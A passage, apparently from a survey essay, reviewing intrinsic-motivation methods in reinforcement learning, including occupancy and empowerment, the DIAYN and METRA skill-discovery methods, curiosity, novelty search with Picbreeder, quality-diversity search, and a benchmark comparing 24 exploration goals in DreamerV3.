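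Other simulations include a cart that makes the pole it balances "dance", a prey animal that plays hide-and-seek with a predator, and an agent that shows what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a basic form of altruism towards a pet. These names describe how the behaviour looks to people. The agents behave this way because it keeps more paths open, and they have no goal of playing or helping.

They also argue mathematically for measuring occupancy by entropy. They require that a rare path counts for more than a common one, that the measure changes smoothly with probability, and that the occupancy of a long path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Only entropy meets all three conditions. Mutual information does not meet the last. In Belikov's example of two button presses, the whole path has 1 bit of mutual information and its parts have none.

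This makes occupancy easier to compute than empowerment, because an agent can work out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that follow it. It doesn't show that occupancy is a better goal, since someone who cares about control could reject the requirement that the parts add up.

Causal entropic forces, an earlier proposal, push an agent towards situations from which many different end states are possible after a fixed time. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own formula that counts only the variety of final states and ignores what happens on the way. They object to methods that need an arbitrary time limit. An agent that looks exactly one minute ahead, for instance, has no reason to charge a battery that will last two minutes. The occupancy principle has no such cut-off, but the designer must still choose its discount factor, and the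 cliff example shows how much the agent's behaviour depends on that choice.

### Comparing the three goals

If β is negative, the same formula penalises unpredictable results, so the agent prefers actions with reliable effects, roughly as an empowerment agent does. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that agents that seek empowerment or minimise free energy tend to settle into fixed behaviour, while their own agent keeps varying its behaviour.

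*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent could tell whether a corner had food only by standing in it. The occupancy agent kept moving between the two corners. The empowerment agent and an agent that minimised expected free energy mostly stayed near one corner, where they had more control and could learn more about the food.

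The occupancy reward in this test counted only the variety of actions, so the agent earned no reward directly for travelling between corners. Its trips are good evidence that the goal can produce journeys as well as fidgeting. They don't necessarily make the occupancy agent better, because staying near a reliable source of food is also a reasonable way to survive.

The result for free energy also depends on the settings. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave that agent no preferences except to avoid running out of energy, and they note that the value it assigns to death affects how cautious it is. A separate parameter controls how randomly it acts. Moreno-Bote also helped develop the occupancy principle, so an independent test would be useful.

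### Varied behaviour and complex behaviour

An agent that presses four buttons at random has the most varied behaviour possible with four buttons, but that behaviour isn't complex. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that in open space, without obstacles or hunger, their agent should walk at random. Its behaviour in the four rooms was interesting because the combination of walls, limited energy and scattered food forced it to give up some variety at the right moments, which a random walker would not do except by chance.

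A world can also offer so much easy variety that the agent never has to do anything difficult. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a gambler at an enormous roulette table who plays forever because there are so many possible bets. With 100 possible bets at each spin and a discount factor of 0.9, this future has a value of ln 100/0.1, or about 46, compared with 13.9 for walking around freely. With β = 0, a panel of 100 disconnected buttons is just as attractive, even though pressing them has no effect and the panel's empowerment is therefore zero.

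The same thing can happen with an agent's own body, since jerky, random limb movements produce a lot of entropy. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that pain and fatigue may have evolved partly to keep animals from damaging their joints this way. A simulated robot has neither, so its designer would have to add something similar.

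## Learning distinct skills without a task, then reusing them

Skill discovery methods try to train a single policy to perform several different behaviours, called skills, each of which it can repeat when told to. Random button presses are also varied, but the agent can't later repeat one on request. Once there is a task, the agent can choose among its skills or string them together.

### A reward for being recognisable

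Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced one of the best-known methods, DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the program draws a label z at random, say a number from 1 to 10. The policy receives the label with every observation and keeps it for the whole episode. A second network, the classifier, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses the label. The reward is

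r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label.

With ten equally likely labels, p(z) is 0.1. A classifier that does no better than chance also gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, so the reward is zero. The reward rises to ln 5 (about 1.6) at a probability of 0.5, and to ln 10 (about 2.3) at a probability of 1. The classifier and policy networks train together, so the classifier gets better at recognising the skills while the policy makes them easier to recognise.

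The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and state. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore describe the method as empowerment for an agent whose actions are whole skills. They add a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that moves randomly stays recognisable only if other skills keep away from nearby states, so the bonus should push the skills apart.

The term −ln p(z) is the same in every state, but without it the reward would never be positive, and the best policy would be to end each episode as soon as possible. The labels also have to stay equally likely. When the researchers let the program learn how often to draw each label, as an earlier method had done, the number of skills in effective use fell to about a tenth, because skills that were already distinct got most of the practice.

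### What the simulated bodies learned

A simulated "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line.

Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills on the usual tasks for these bodies, which reward running forwards. Some of the hopper's skills reached at least 1,000 points, while agents trained on the score typically get 1,000 to 3,000. A hopper can reach 1,000 just by standing up for the whole episode. None of the ant's skills scored more than 1,000, and an ant that does nothing gets nearly that many points from a bonus for survival.

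For later tasks, the researchers first took the skill that scored highest on the task and trained it further on that score. All three bodies learned faster this way than from a random start. The comparison leaves out the pretraining steps because it assumes that practice without a task reward doesn't need to be counted.

In a harder test, a second policy chose which skill to use next. It chose every 10 steps for a cheetah facing hurdles 25 centimetres high, and every 100 steps for an ant that had to visit five waypoints in order and was rewarded only on reaching each one. This did better than two standard learning algorithms and an agent with an exploration bonus. The ant improved further when the classifier was given only the ant's centre of mass, because the skills then had to differ in where the ant went. Restricting the classifier in this way required knowing beforehand that the task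 would involve moving to different places.

### From distinguishability to distance

DIAYN's main weakness is that its classifier can tell skills apart by very small differences. Suppose one skill leans slightly to the left and another slightly to the right. If the classifier can detect the angle perfectly, both earn ln 2, or about 0.69, at every step, which is the maximum for two labels. Two skills that run a hundred metres in opposite directions can't earn more per step, and may earn less at the start, before they have moved apart.

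Eysenbach and colleagues knew that slight differences were enough, and they relied on the bonus for random actions to prevent the problem. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, argue that methods of this kind still often end up with simple, static behaviours. Their own method, METRA, rewards distance instead. A network φ places every state on a map with a few dimensions, each skill z is a direction on the map, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

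r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

If z is (1, 0) and the agent moves from (3, 1) to (3.8, 1.2) on the map, the reward is 0.8.

The network could inflate this reward by stretching the map, so training limits the distance between consecutive states to 1. Two states can then be no further apart on the map than the number of steps between them. Over an episode, the rewards add up to how far the agent ends up from its start on the map in direction z. A leaning pose that takes five steps to reach can earn at most 5, however long the agent holds it, while a place 200 steps away can earn up to 200. Because φ is trained on the same objective, it tends to use its few dimensions for whatever takes the most steps to cross, which for an ant is the floor rather than the range of its leg angles.

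Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. In two of them, which used a four-legged robot and a humanoid, the agent saw only small camera images, and only METRA learned to move the robot around. The researchers had coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. Methods that only explore, including RND and disagreement, failed to cover the space even with the ant, which got its joint positions directly. An agent that only explores can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere.

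A second policy that chose among METRA's learned skills achieved the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. The agent can also use the map to reach a goal without further training, by picking the skill that points from its current position to the goal. On five tasks of this kind, METRA did better than LEXA, a method designed for reaching goals.

Distances on the map are the same in both directions. If falling off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 200, the top and bottom can be at most 1 apart on the map, so the agent has little incentive to climb. Park and colleagues say this mattered little in their environments, where most movements are easy to reverse.

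### What explains METRA's advantage

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's way of training the map is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on mutual information. They therefore disagree with Park and colleagues, who present METRA as a break with mutual information. In practice, the limit on step length also holds only on average, not for every pair of consecutive states.

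Zheng and colleagues argue that the important difference is in the policy's reward. The usual reward compares how well a movement fits the current skill with how well it would fit all the others. This comparison penalises movements more the longer they are on the map, and METRA leaves that penalty out. Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, which performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. This is good evidence that mutual information can produce skills that cover ground, as long as the reward doesn't discourage large movements.

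*METRA*'s humanoid learned to move in different directions, but this result may not extend to general control of a human-like body. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested the method on a range of tasks for a simulated humanoid and reports near-zero performance on all of them. The paper conjectures that every other existing method for discovering skills without supervision would perform just as poorly.

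### Skills on real robots

Most of this research has been done only in simulation, but two projects from 2025 used real four-legged robots. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) trained skills in simulation and transferred them to a robot without further training. It used METRA for the robot's position and DIAYN for its orientation, because distance matters less for tilting, which is limited, than for walking, which can continue indefinitely. An operator could combine the skills, for example by making the robot duck while turning. On later tasks, the skills performed about as well as policies trained with hand-written rewards.

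Cathomen and colleagues warn that intrinsic rewards alone often produce aggressive or unsafe movements, because these rewards don't depend on what the hardware can withstand. They therefore added a reward for standing stably and penalties for high joint speeds and forces. They also trained on mirrored copies of the robot's experience, so that practice on one side helped the other. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds symmetry into the map itself and otherwise follows METRA's training procedure.

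Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a Unitree A1 robot without simulation, using five hours of its own movements, to find many different ways of walking forwards. The learning wasn't purely intrinsic, because the robot got a reward for forward speed and people defined which postures were safe.

The variety helped when the researchers disabled joints or whole legs. The robot tried its skills to find one that still worked, and it recovered from damage to its back left leg within eight attempts. It outperformed the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot and in five of nine in simulation. The real-world results come from only two runs, and in simulation a method with just eight gaits, all nearly optimal, coped better with the loss of entire legs.

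### Behaviours that come and go

DIAYN and METRA retain their skills partly because they keep practising all of them throughout training. An agent rewarded only for curiosity has no labels to practise. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, showed that such an agent can learn impressive behaviours and then lose them. Their method, SelMo, rewards the error of a world model's predictions:

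r = tanh(10 × squared error)

The function tanh keeps the reward below 1. A squared error of 0.01 earns about 0.10, and one of 0.1 earns about 0.76.

They trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes and a simulated humanoid for 100,000 episodes each. An episode lasted 20 seconds for the arm, which adds up to about 23 days of practice. These are the main stages in one run of each:

| Episodes (approximate) | Arm | Humanoid |
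|---|---|---|
| Up to 15,000 | Pushes both cubes around, then up the sloping walls of the bin | Learns to stay upright, then stumbles back and forth |
| 15,000–30,000 | Concentrates on the red cube and learns to lift it without using the walls | Continues to stumble, with small steps |
| 30,000–55,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Swings its arms to take bigger steps, balances on one foot, sits down |
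| 55,000–100,000 | Balances cubes on their edges, then tries to move both at once | Walks again, with quick turns and backward leaps, and returns to balancing |

The simulation gave the humanoid an incentive to stay upright by ending an episode as soon as its hips tilted more than 15 degrees. Burda and colleagues had removed this kind of ending from their games because it rewards survival. Balancing on one foot is better evidence for curiosity, since the humanoid could have avoided falling by standing on both feet.

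The arm's behaviour is more impressive because no such rule made it pick anything up. But Groth and colleagues gave the agent the exact position and speed of each cube instead of camera images. The world model had little to predict besides the arm and the cubes, so it isn't surprising that the agent focused on the cubes.

None of these behaviours was permanent. As the arm kept lifting the red cube, the model got better at predicting the result, so the reward shrank. The policy then shifted to less predictable behaviour, such as carrying the cube away, and Groth and colleagues explain that the new behaviour overwrote the old one.

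### Saving the policy before it changes

Their remedy was to save a snapshot of the policy every 100 episodes, giving 1,000 per run. To test whether these snapshots were useful, Groth and colleagues trained a new policy to lift the red cube for a task reward. It started from random weights but could use five snapshots as auxiliary skills, which stayed fixed while the new policy learned. The researchers picked the five at random from one of three periods: the first 10,000 episodes, episodes 10,000 to 20,000, or 20,000 to 30,000.

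Groth and colleagues compared this with SAC-X, a method that used hand-written rewards for reaching and moving the red cube as steps towards lifting it. Over five runs each, agents with snapshots from either of the later periods learned about as well as the SAC-X agents. The learning curves rise fastest with snapshots from episodes 10,000 to 20,000. Curiosity had therefore produced intermediate steps about as useful as the ones people designed for the task.

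The target task suited this method, though. The curious arm already favoured the red cube and lifted it regularly between about 20,000 and 35,000 episodes, so some of the snapshots could probably do much of the task already. Lifting the blue cube or stacking the two would have been a harder test. The published comparison also doesn't include an agent that learned the task without any auxiliary skills, so it doesn't show how much time the snapshots saved. Producing the snapshots took up to 30,000 episodes of curious practice.

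The experiment supports using an intrinsic goal to produce skills that can be saved and reused. Keeping only the final policy, which tried to move two cubes at once, would have lost the more useful skills that had appeared tens of thousands of episodes earlier. Curiosity stopped rewarding lifting once it became predictable, and a task reward was needed to turn the saved skills into reliable lifting.

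Groth and colleagues leave open the problem of deciding which parts to keep. They had measured when the arm was lifting cubes, but an engineer who doesn't yet know the task can't make that check. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead describes an agent called Wayfarer that learns its skills and its task together. It learns the skills from the experience produced by its choices for the task. This ties the skills to the task from the start, but gives up learning them before anyone knows what the task will be.

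## Searching for novelty instead of the target

Groth and colleagues' curiosity-driven robot arm learned skills that later helped with a task it had never practised. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) went further, claiming that for some tasks the best way to reach the goal is to ignore it and look for anything new.

Evolutionary algorithms try out many candidates, pick the best and breed slightly altered copies of them. They usually score candidates by how close they come to the goal, a measure called fitness. Novelty search instead scores candidates by how much they differ from what the search has already produced. It scores each candidate once, after its whole run, whereas the intrinsic rewards described so far are given at every step.

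### How the search works

In these experiments, each candidate is a small neural network that controls a robot. The search repeats five steps:

1. Let every candidate control the robot for a fixed time.
2. Describe its behaviour in a few numbers. In a maze, these are the coordinates of the point where the robot ended up.
3. Calculate its novelty, the average distance to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
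4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed the most novel candidates.

As a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Suppose the goal of a maze is at (5, 10), just behind a wall, and four earlier robots ended at (5, 8), (4, 8), (5, 7) and (1, 1). Robot A now ends at (4, 7) and robot B at (9, 2). We can measure a robot's novelty as the mean squared distance from its endpoint to the two nearest earlier endpoints; Lehman and Stanley also used squared distances. A's two squared distances are 1 and 1, so its novelty is 1. B's are 41 and 52, so its novelty is 46.5. A is 3.2 from the goal, while B is 8.9 away, so a search for the goal selects A as a parent and novelty search selects B. If the only way round the wall starts in the lower right corner, B is the better parent.

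This is an example of deception, where raising the fitness score leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley compare it to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and you have to push them together first to get out.

### Mazes and a walking robot

They tested novelty search in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. The algorithm underneath was NEAT, which starts with very small networks and adds parts to them over the generations. Only the score used for selection differed. Each of the 40 runs per method could make up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one candidate's attempt at the maze:

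| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search solved the maze almost every time, so it does more than search at random.

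In the other test, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. It could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to begin by rewarding different ways of falling over. Once the search had found those, a robot could do something new only by staying on its feet for longer.

Over 50 runs of about 600,000 evaluations each, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres with selection for distance. The best single robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, against 6.8 metres with selection for distance. The novelty search walkers also had simpler networks, with 88 connections on average against 273.

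The walking result is less surprising given how novelty was measured. A robot's behaviour was described by its position at each second, so a robot that ended up far from all the others counted as very novel. Distance itself was not rewarded, but space near the start was limited, so walking farther was a way to reach new positions.

### Choosing what counts as different

The formula for novelty is the same in every environment, but someone has to choose how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions in the hard maze. Recording 200 points along the robot's route instead of one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.

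The wrong kind of description hurt novelty search, which solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs when each robot was described only by its distance from the goal. A robot halfway along the right route then looks the same as one in a dead end at the same distance, so the search may discard the robot on the right route.

Novelty search also needs a limited space. With two of the outer walls removed, robots could leave the maze and reach new places just by driving in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2.

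Later work found the same weakness. *Abandoning Objectives* had argued that physics and walls usually keep the number of possible behaviours manageable, but *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and calls describing behaviour its most challenging part. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) reports that the search can spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead to anything promising. The maze result therefore depends a good deal on people having known that location mattered and having enclosed the maze with a wall.

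### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Lehman turned these results into a general argument in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Reaching an ambitious goal takes many stepping stones, which often look nothing like the goal, so a search that scores candidates by their resemblance to the goal discards them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that such a score helps less as the goal becomes more ambitious. It may be better to collect whatever is new or interesting and build on it.

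Their main evidence is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. A visitor picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program produced altered copies of them. Visitors could publish the result, and anyone could breed it further. A small network generated each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into its brightness.

The best-known picture is a skull that took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't trying to make a skull.

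Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder images and made them the targets of an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm and kind of network, with 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and selected those that best matched the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations:

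| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful copies of the crescent had 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, because the search had patched them together from many small improvements.

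One objection is that the score for resemblance was bad. Woolley and Stanley answer that a stricter score would be worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would be rejected sooner. I think their answer holds for this kind of search, but other searches do reach the targets.

 

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, recreates Picbreeder images well if the network's structure is fixed beforehand (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). So aiming for a target can work, and failures to recreate these images are partly due to the search method.

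The comparison is also uneven because nobody had asked for the skull in advance. It is one of 9,758 published images for which records survive, and finding something interesting among that many is easier than producing an image chosen beforehand. Woolley and Stanley reply that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting pictures, of which the skull is only one. That's fair, but it means Picbreeder is evidence that people without a shared target find good things, not that they can find a particular thing. Visitors who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating.

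The visitors weren't looking only for novelty either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of someone who is breeding an image of an egg, notices that one of its offspring looks like a teapot, and pursues that instead. This takes a person who knows what a teapot is, whereas novelty search would score the teapot no higher than an equally unusual smudge.

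### Novelty with a measure of quality

Quality-diversity search keeps the variety but also scores how good each candidate is. One version gives novelty search a second objective, local competition, in which a candidate competes on quality only with others that behave similarly, so one that hops clumsily doesn't have to beat one that runs well.

*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes another version, MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps at most one candidate in each. It picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate there and works out which cell the offspring belongs to. It keeps the offspring if that cell is empty or if the offspring scores higher than the candidate already there.

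Suppose the cells are regions of a maze and the score is the battery charge left at the end. A robot that reaches an empty region with 20 per cent charge stays in the collection. A robot with 60 per cent doesn't, if another has reached the same region with 70. Weak candidates in unusual places therefore survive long enough to become stepping stones. (Go-Explore's archive of game states to return to works in a similar way.)

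Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, found that quality-diversity search matched the Picbreeder images far better than a search for resemblance alone. Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary genetic algorithm on a robot navigation task. They found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites, although the strength of that evidence depended on how they encoded the robot's controller.

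These results support the claim that stepping stones matter, but they weaken the case for abandoning the goal, because a search can keep its target as long as it also preserves variety. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) treats pure novelty search, which tries to cover as many behaviours as possible, as a separate problem from optimisation that uses novelty to escape dead ends.

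POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, applies the idea to environments as well. It maintains a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged agent learning to cross it. It periodically mutates the courses and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents, favouring those unlike earlier ones. It also tests agents on each other's courses, so that a skill learned on one can help solve another.

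This addresses the problem that a search in a fixed maze eventually runs out of new things to find. Still, the designers decided which kinds of obstacles a course could contain, and the method selected courses for novelty but trained each agent to walk using a task reward for getting across.

### Letting a model judge what is interesting

Lehman and Stanley saw that a search for novelty can go on forever finding new behaviours that aren't interesting. Long after a robot has solved a maze, the search can keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points. They left the question of how interesting complexity differs from other complexity for later research.

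Some methods guide the search with models trained on human writing and pictures. *OMNI* (2023) uses such models to choose tasks for an agent to practise that are interesting as well as learnable. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the approach to environments written in code. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses models that can compare images with text to guide a search through simulations of artificial life.

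Earle and colleagues tested the idea directly by replacing Picbreeder's visitors with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session the model chose a picture to start from, bred it for 20 generations and published the result. (When the model could decide when to publish, it did so quickly and ended the session.) In some runs, the model received one of up to 1,000 short personality descriptions at the start of each session.

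They measured how well the published pictures matched the names of 1,824 objects, how varied the pictures looked, and how varied their captions were. Higher is better in each column:

| Who selected the pictures | Match to known objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
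| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model produced more recognisable pictures than chance did, but hardly more variety. It repeatedly chose the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies of the same form. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random ones raised the two measures of variety to 0.638 and 0.717 without making the pictures less recognisable.

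With 1,000 personalities, the captions were slightly more varied than those of the human archive, but 10 to 20 per cent of the resulting archive was noisy, psychedelic patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect something that isn't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions, so the patterns may have skewed the measurement of variety as well as the selection.

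Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison between a model's taste and people's. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) looked at which theorems in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs, mathematicians had marked as main results, put on lists or given names. A language model rated how significant each theorem was from its statement alone. Within a field, it ranked a theorem marked as a main result above an unmarked one in 76 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

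A weighted sum of simple measurements, such as the length of the statement and the proof, reached 78 per cent, and combining it with the model reached 81. The model's own result is respectable because, unlike the weighted sum, it was not trained on the mathematicians' choices. When the model could also see the proofs, it beat the measurements only on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge is presumably less useful for judging a theorem in a field that doesn't exist yet.

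These methods bring human preferences back in. The models learn what is interesting from what people have written, drawn and singled out, so the reward isn't intrinsic in Belikov's sense of being computed only from the agent's own observations. But people still don't have to write a new reward for each task. Picbreeder also relied on human taste from the start, so its success isn't evidence that a search can work without it.

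Human taste is a sensible guide for a program that makes pictures or theorems for people. But *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that an agent meant to make discoveries on its own must also recognise progress where human intuition can't guide it, and that there's no reason to assume today's language models can. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes a definition that doesn't depend on human taste, in which a discovery is interesting if it lets the agent build things it couldn't before. By that definition, the crescent that led to the skull was interesting, though it's hard to see how anyone could have known this at the time.

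## Twenty-four intrinsic goals compared in one agent

Researchers have mostly tested each intrinsic goal in an agent of their own choosing, so a goal can look good because of the learning algorithm used with it. Ali Taïga and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared four exploration bonuses in Atari games. Keller and colleagues also avoided it, comparing 24 intrinsic goals in one agent, with each goal driving exploration on its own. They judged each goal by the world model the agent had built by the end, because they think experience is valuable if it helps an agent predict the results of its actions and use those predictions later.

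### How the agent keeps exploration and the task apart

All 24 goals run in versions of DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policies inside its own world model. It repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happened.
2. The world model learns from the stored experience to predict what follows from each action.
3. Starting from situations it has really met, the agent uses the model to imagine the next 15 steps.
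4. The intrinsic goal scores the imagined steps, and an exploration policy learns to raise that score.
5. The exploration policy goes back to the environment and collects new experience.

A separate task policy also trains in imagination, but on task reward. During exploration, its training doesn't change the world model or the exploration policy. The intrinsic goal doesn't train the world model directly either, so it can affect the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

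Keller and colleagues then test the task policy without any practice aimed at the task (zero-shot) and after a little practice (few-shot). Even in the zero-shot test, the agent has some information about the task, because the task policy uses a reward predictor that learned from the task rewards found during exploration. An agent that found no rewards while exploring would have little information to use.

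They also tried three kinds of world model. One learns to rebuild each observation, one predicts a compressed version of the next observation, and one matches a compressed version of the current observation.

### Curiosity, entropy and competency

The goals fall into three families:

| Family | What earns reward | Goals | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Error, uncertainty or progress in the agent's predictions | 9 | Prediction error, disagreement, learning progress, RND, Never Give Up |
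| Entropy | Reaching states unlike those visited so far | 4 | APT, RE3, Proto-RL, SMM |
| Competency | Actions or skills with recognisably different results | 11 | Empowerment, DIAYN |

METRA isn't among the 11 competency goals, but the simpler method that Zheng and colleagues derived from it is.

The boundaries between the categories are loose, as Keller and colleagues acknowledge. They count RND as curiosity because it uses a prediction error, although it mostly rewards unfamiliar screens. Never Give Up, which builds on RND, could also be classed as an entropy goal. How these two goals are classified matters for the results because both did very well.

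### Rewarding even coverage

Entropy goals reward an agent for spreading its visits evenly over the possible states. In the simplest version the reward is

r = −ln p(s)

where p(s) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state s. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, show why this leads to even coverage. If the agent keeps to one policy for long enough, its average reward per step approaches −Σ p(s) ln p(s), which is the entropy of the states it visits. An agent that splits its time 80, 15 and 5 per cent between three rooms gets 0.22, 1.90 and 3.00 for being in them, or 0.61 nats on average. Equal time in each room would give ln 3, or 1.10, the highest average possible. (The argument assumes an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.)

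Such an agent keeps going back to a room it has rarely visited even if it can predict the room perfectly, whereas a curious agent would stop.

Camera images and joint angles hardly ever repeat exactly, so most entropy goals estimate how crowded a region is from the distance to the nearest stored states. If k of N stored states lie within a distance d, the density there is roughly k divided by N times the volume of that region. In a space with n dimensions the volume grows as dⁿ, so

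−ln(density) ≈ n ln d + a constant

and a larger distance means a rarer state. In the version of APT that Laskin and colleagues tested, the reward is

r = ln(1 + average distance to the k nearest states)

with k = 12. With k = 3 and distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the reward is 0.13. With distances of 1, 2 and 2, it is 0.98. Novelty search uses nearly the same measure.

The result depends on what the distances measure. If they compare raw pixels, a flickering light can seem more novel than an unexplored room. The entropy goals therefore represent states in very different ways. RE3 uses a random network and never trains it, while Proto-RL learns to sort observations into groups.

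### Scores without practice

The 25 control tasks included making a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk and run. The agents received the positions and movements of their bodies instead of images. After a million steps of exploration, many of the goals produced policies that scored as well as an agent trained on the task. Disagreement and Never Give Up were among the best goals.

This is much better than the 40 to 70 per cent of 2021, though the overall score omits some failures. It is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the tasks, so an agent could fail completely at six of the 25 and still score 100 per cent.

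Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, was much harder. The agent sees only images, and many achievements depend on earlier ones, such as collecting the materials for a stone pickaxe. After five million steps of exploration, the agent with the best goal reached 51 per cent of the task-trained agent's score. Plain prediction error did very well, but many of the entropy and competency goals that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks brought no benefit in Craftax.

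Keller and colleagues suspect that competency goals do poorly because they require estimating mutual information from complicated observations. Images can't fully explain the low scores, since other goals still worked well when the walker had only a camera view. Craftax also requires an agent to remember what it has done and plan several achievements ahead, and it lacks the regular physics that helps a world model predict a moving body.

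The test also puts competency goals at a disadvantage. DIAYN mainly produces a set of skills, but the task policy in this study can't use them and has to learn from the recorded experience alone. The empowerment goals are calculated only one step ahead, and some of them omit the search for the best action probabilities. So the study shows that pursuing these goals produced poor experience for learning Craftax, but it leaves open how well an agent with a good set of skills would do there.

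In a simulated kitchen, the agent trained with RND used a robot arm to open the microwave every time. None of the 24 goals led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only the agent trained with Proto-RL succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20 per cent of attempts.

### Scores after a little practice

For the few-shot test, Keller and colleagues reset the task policy and the reward predictor but kept the world model and the stored experience. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9. The agent without pretraining needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, roughly six times as many.

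That figure excludes the five million steps of exploration. A single task takes 5.5 million steps with pretraining, including exploration, and 3.1 million from scratch. If each new task saved as many steps as this one did, pretraining would take fewer steps in total from the second task on (6 million against 6.2 million).

Keller and colleagues attribute the success of Never Give Up to its memory, which tracks novelty over both short and long periods. But the short-term memory in their version covers only the current 15-step imagined sequence, whereas the original compares a state with the whole episode. The Craftax result is strong, but their explanation for it still needs to be tested.

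They also compared simple goals with more elaborate relatives. The figures below show how much pretraining raised the score after practice, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Each is an average over nine settings (the walker with body positions, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three kinds of world model):

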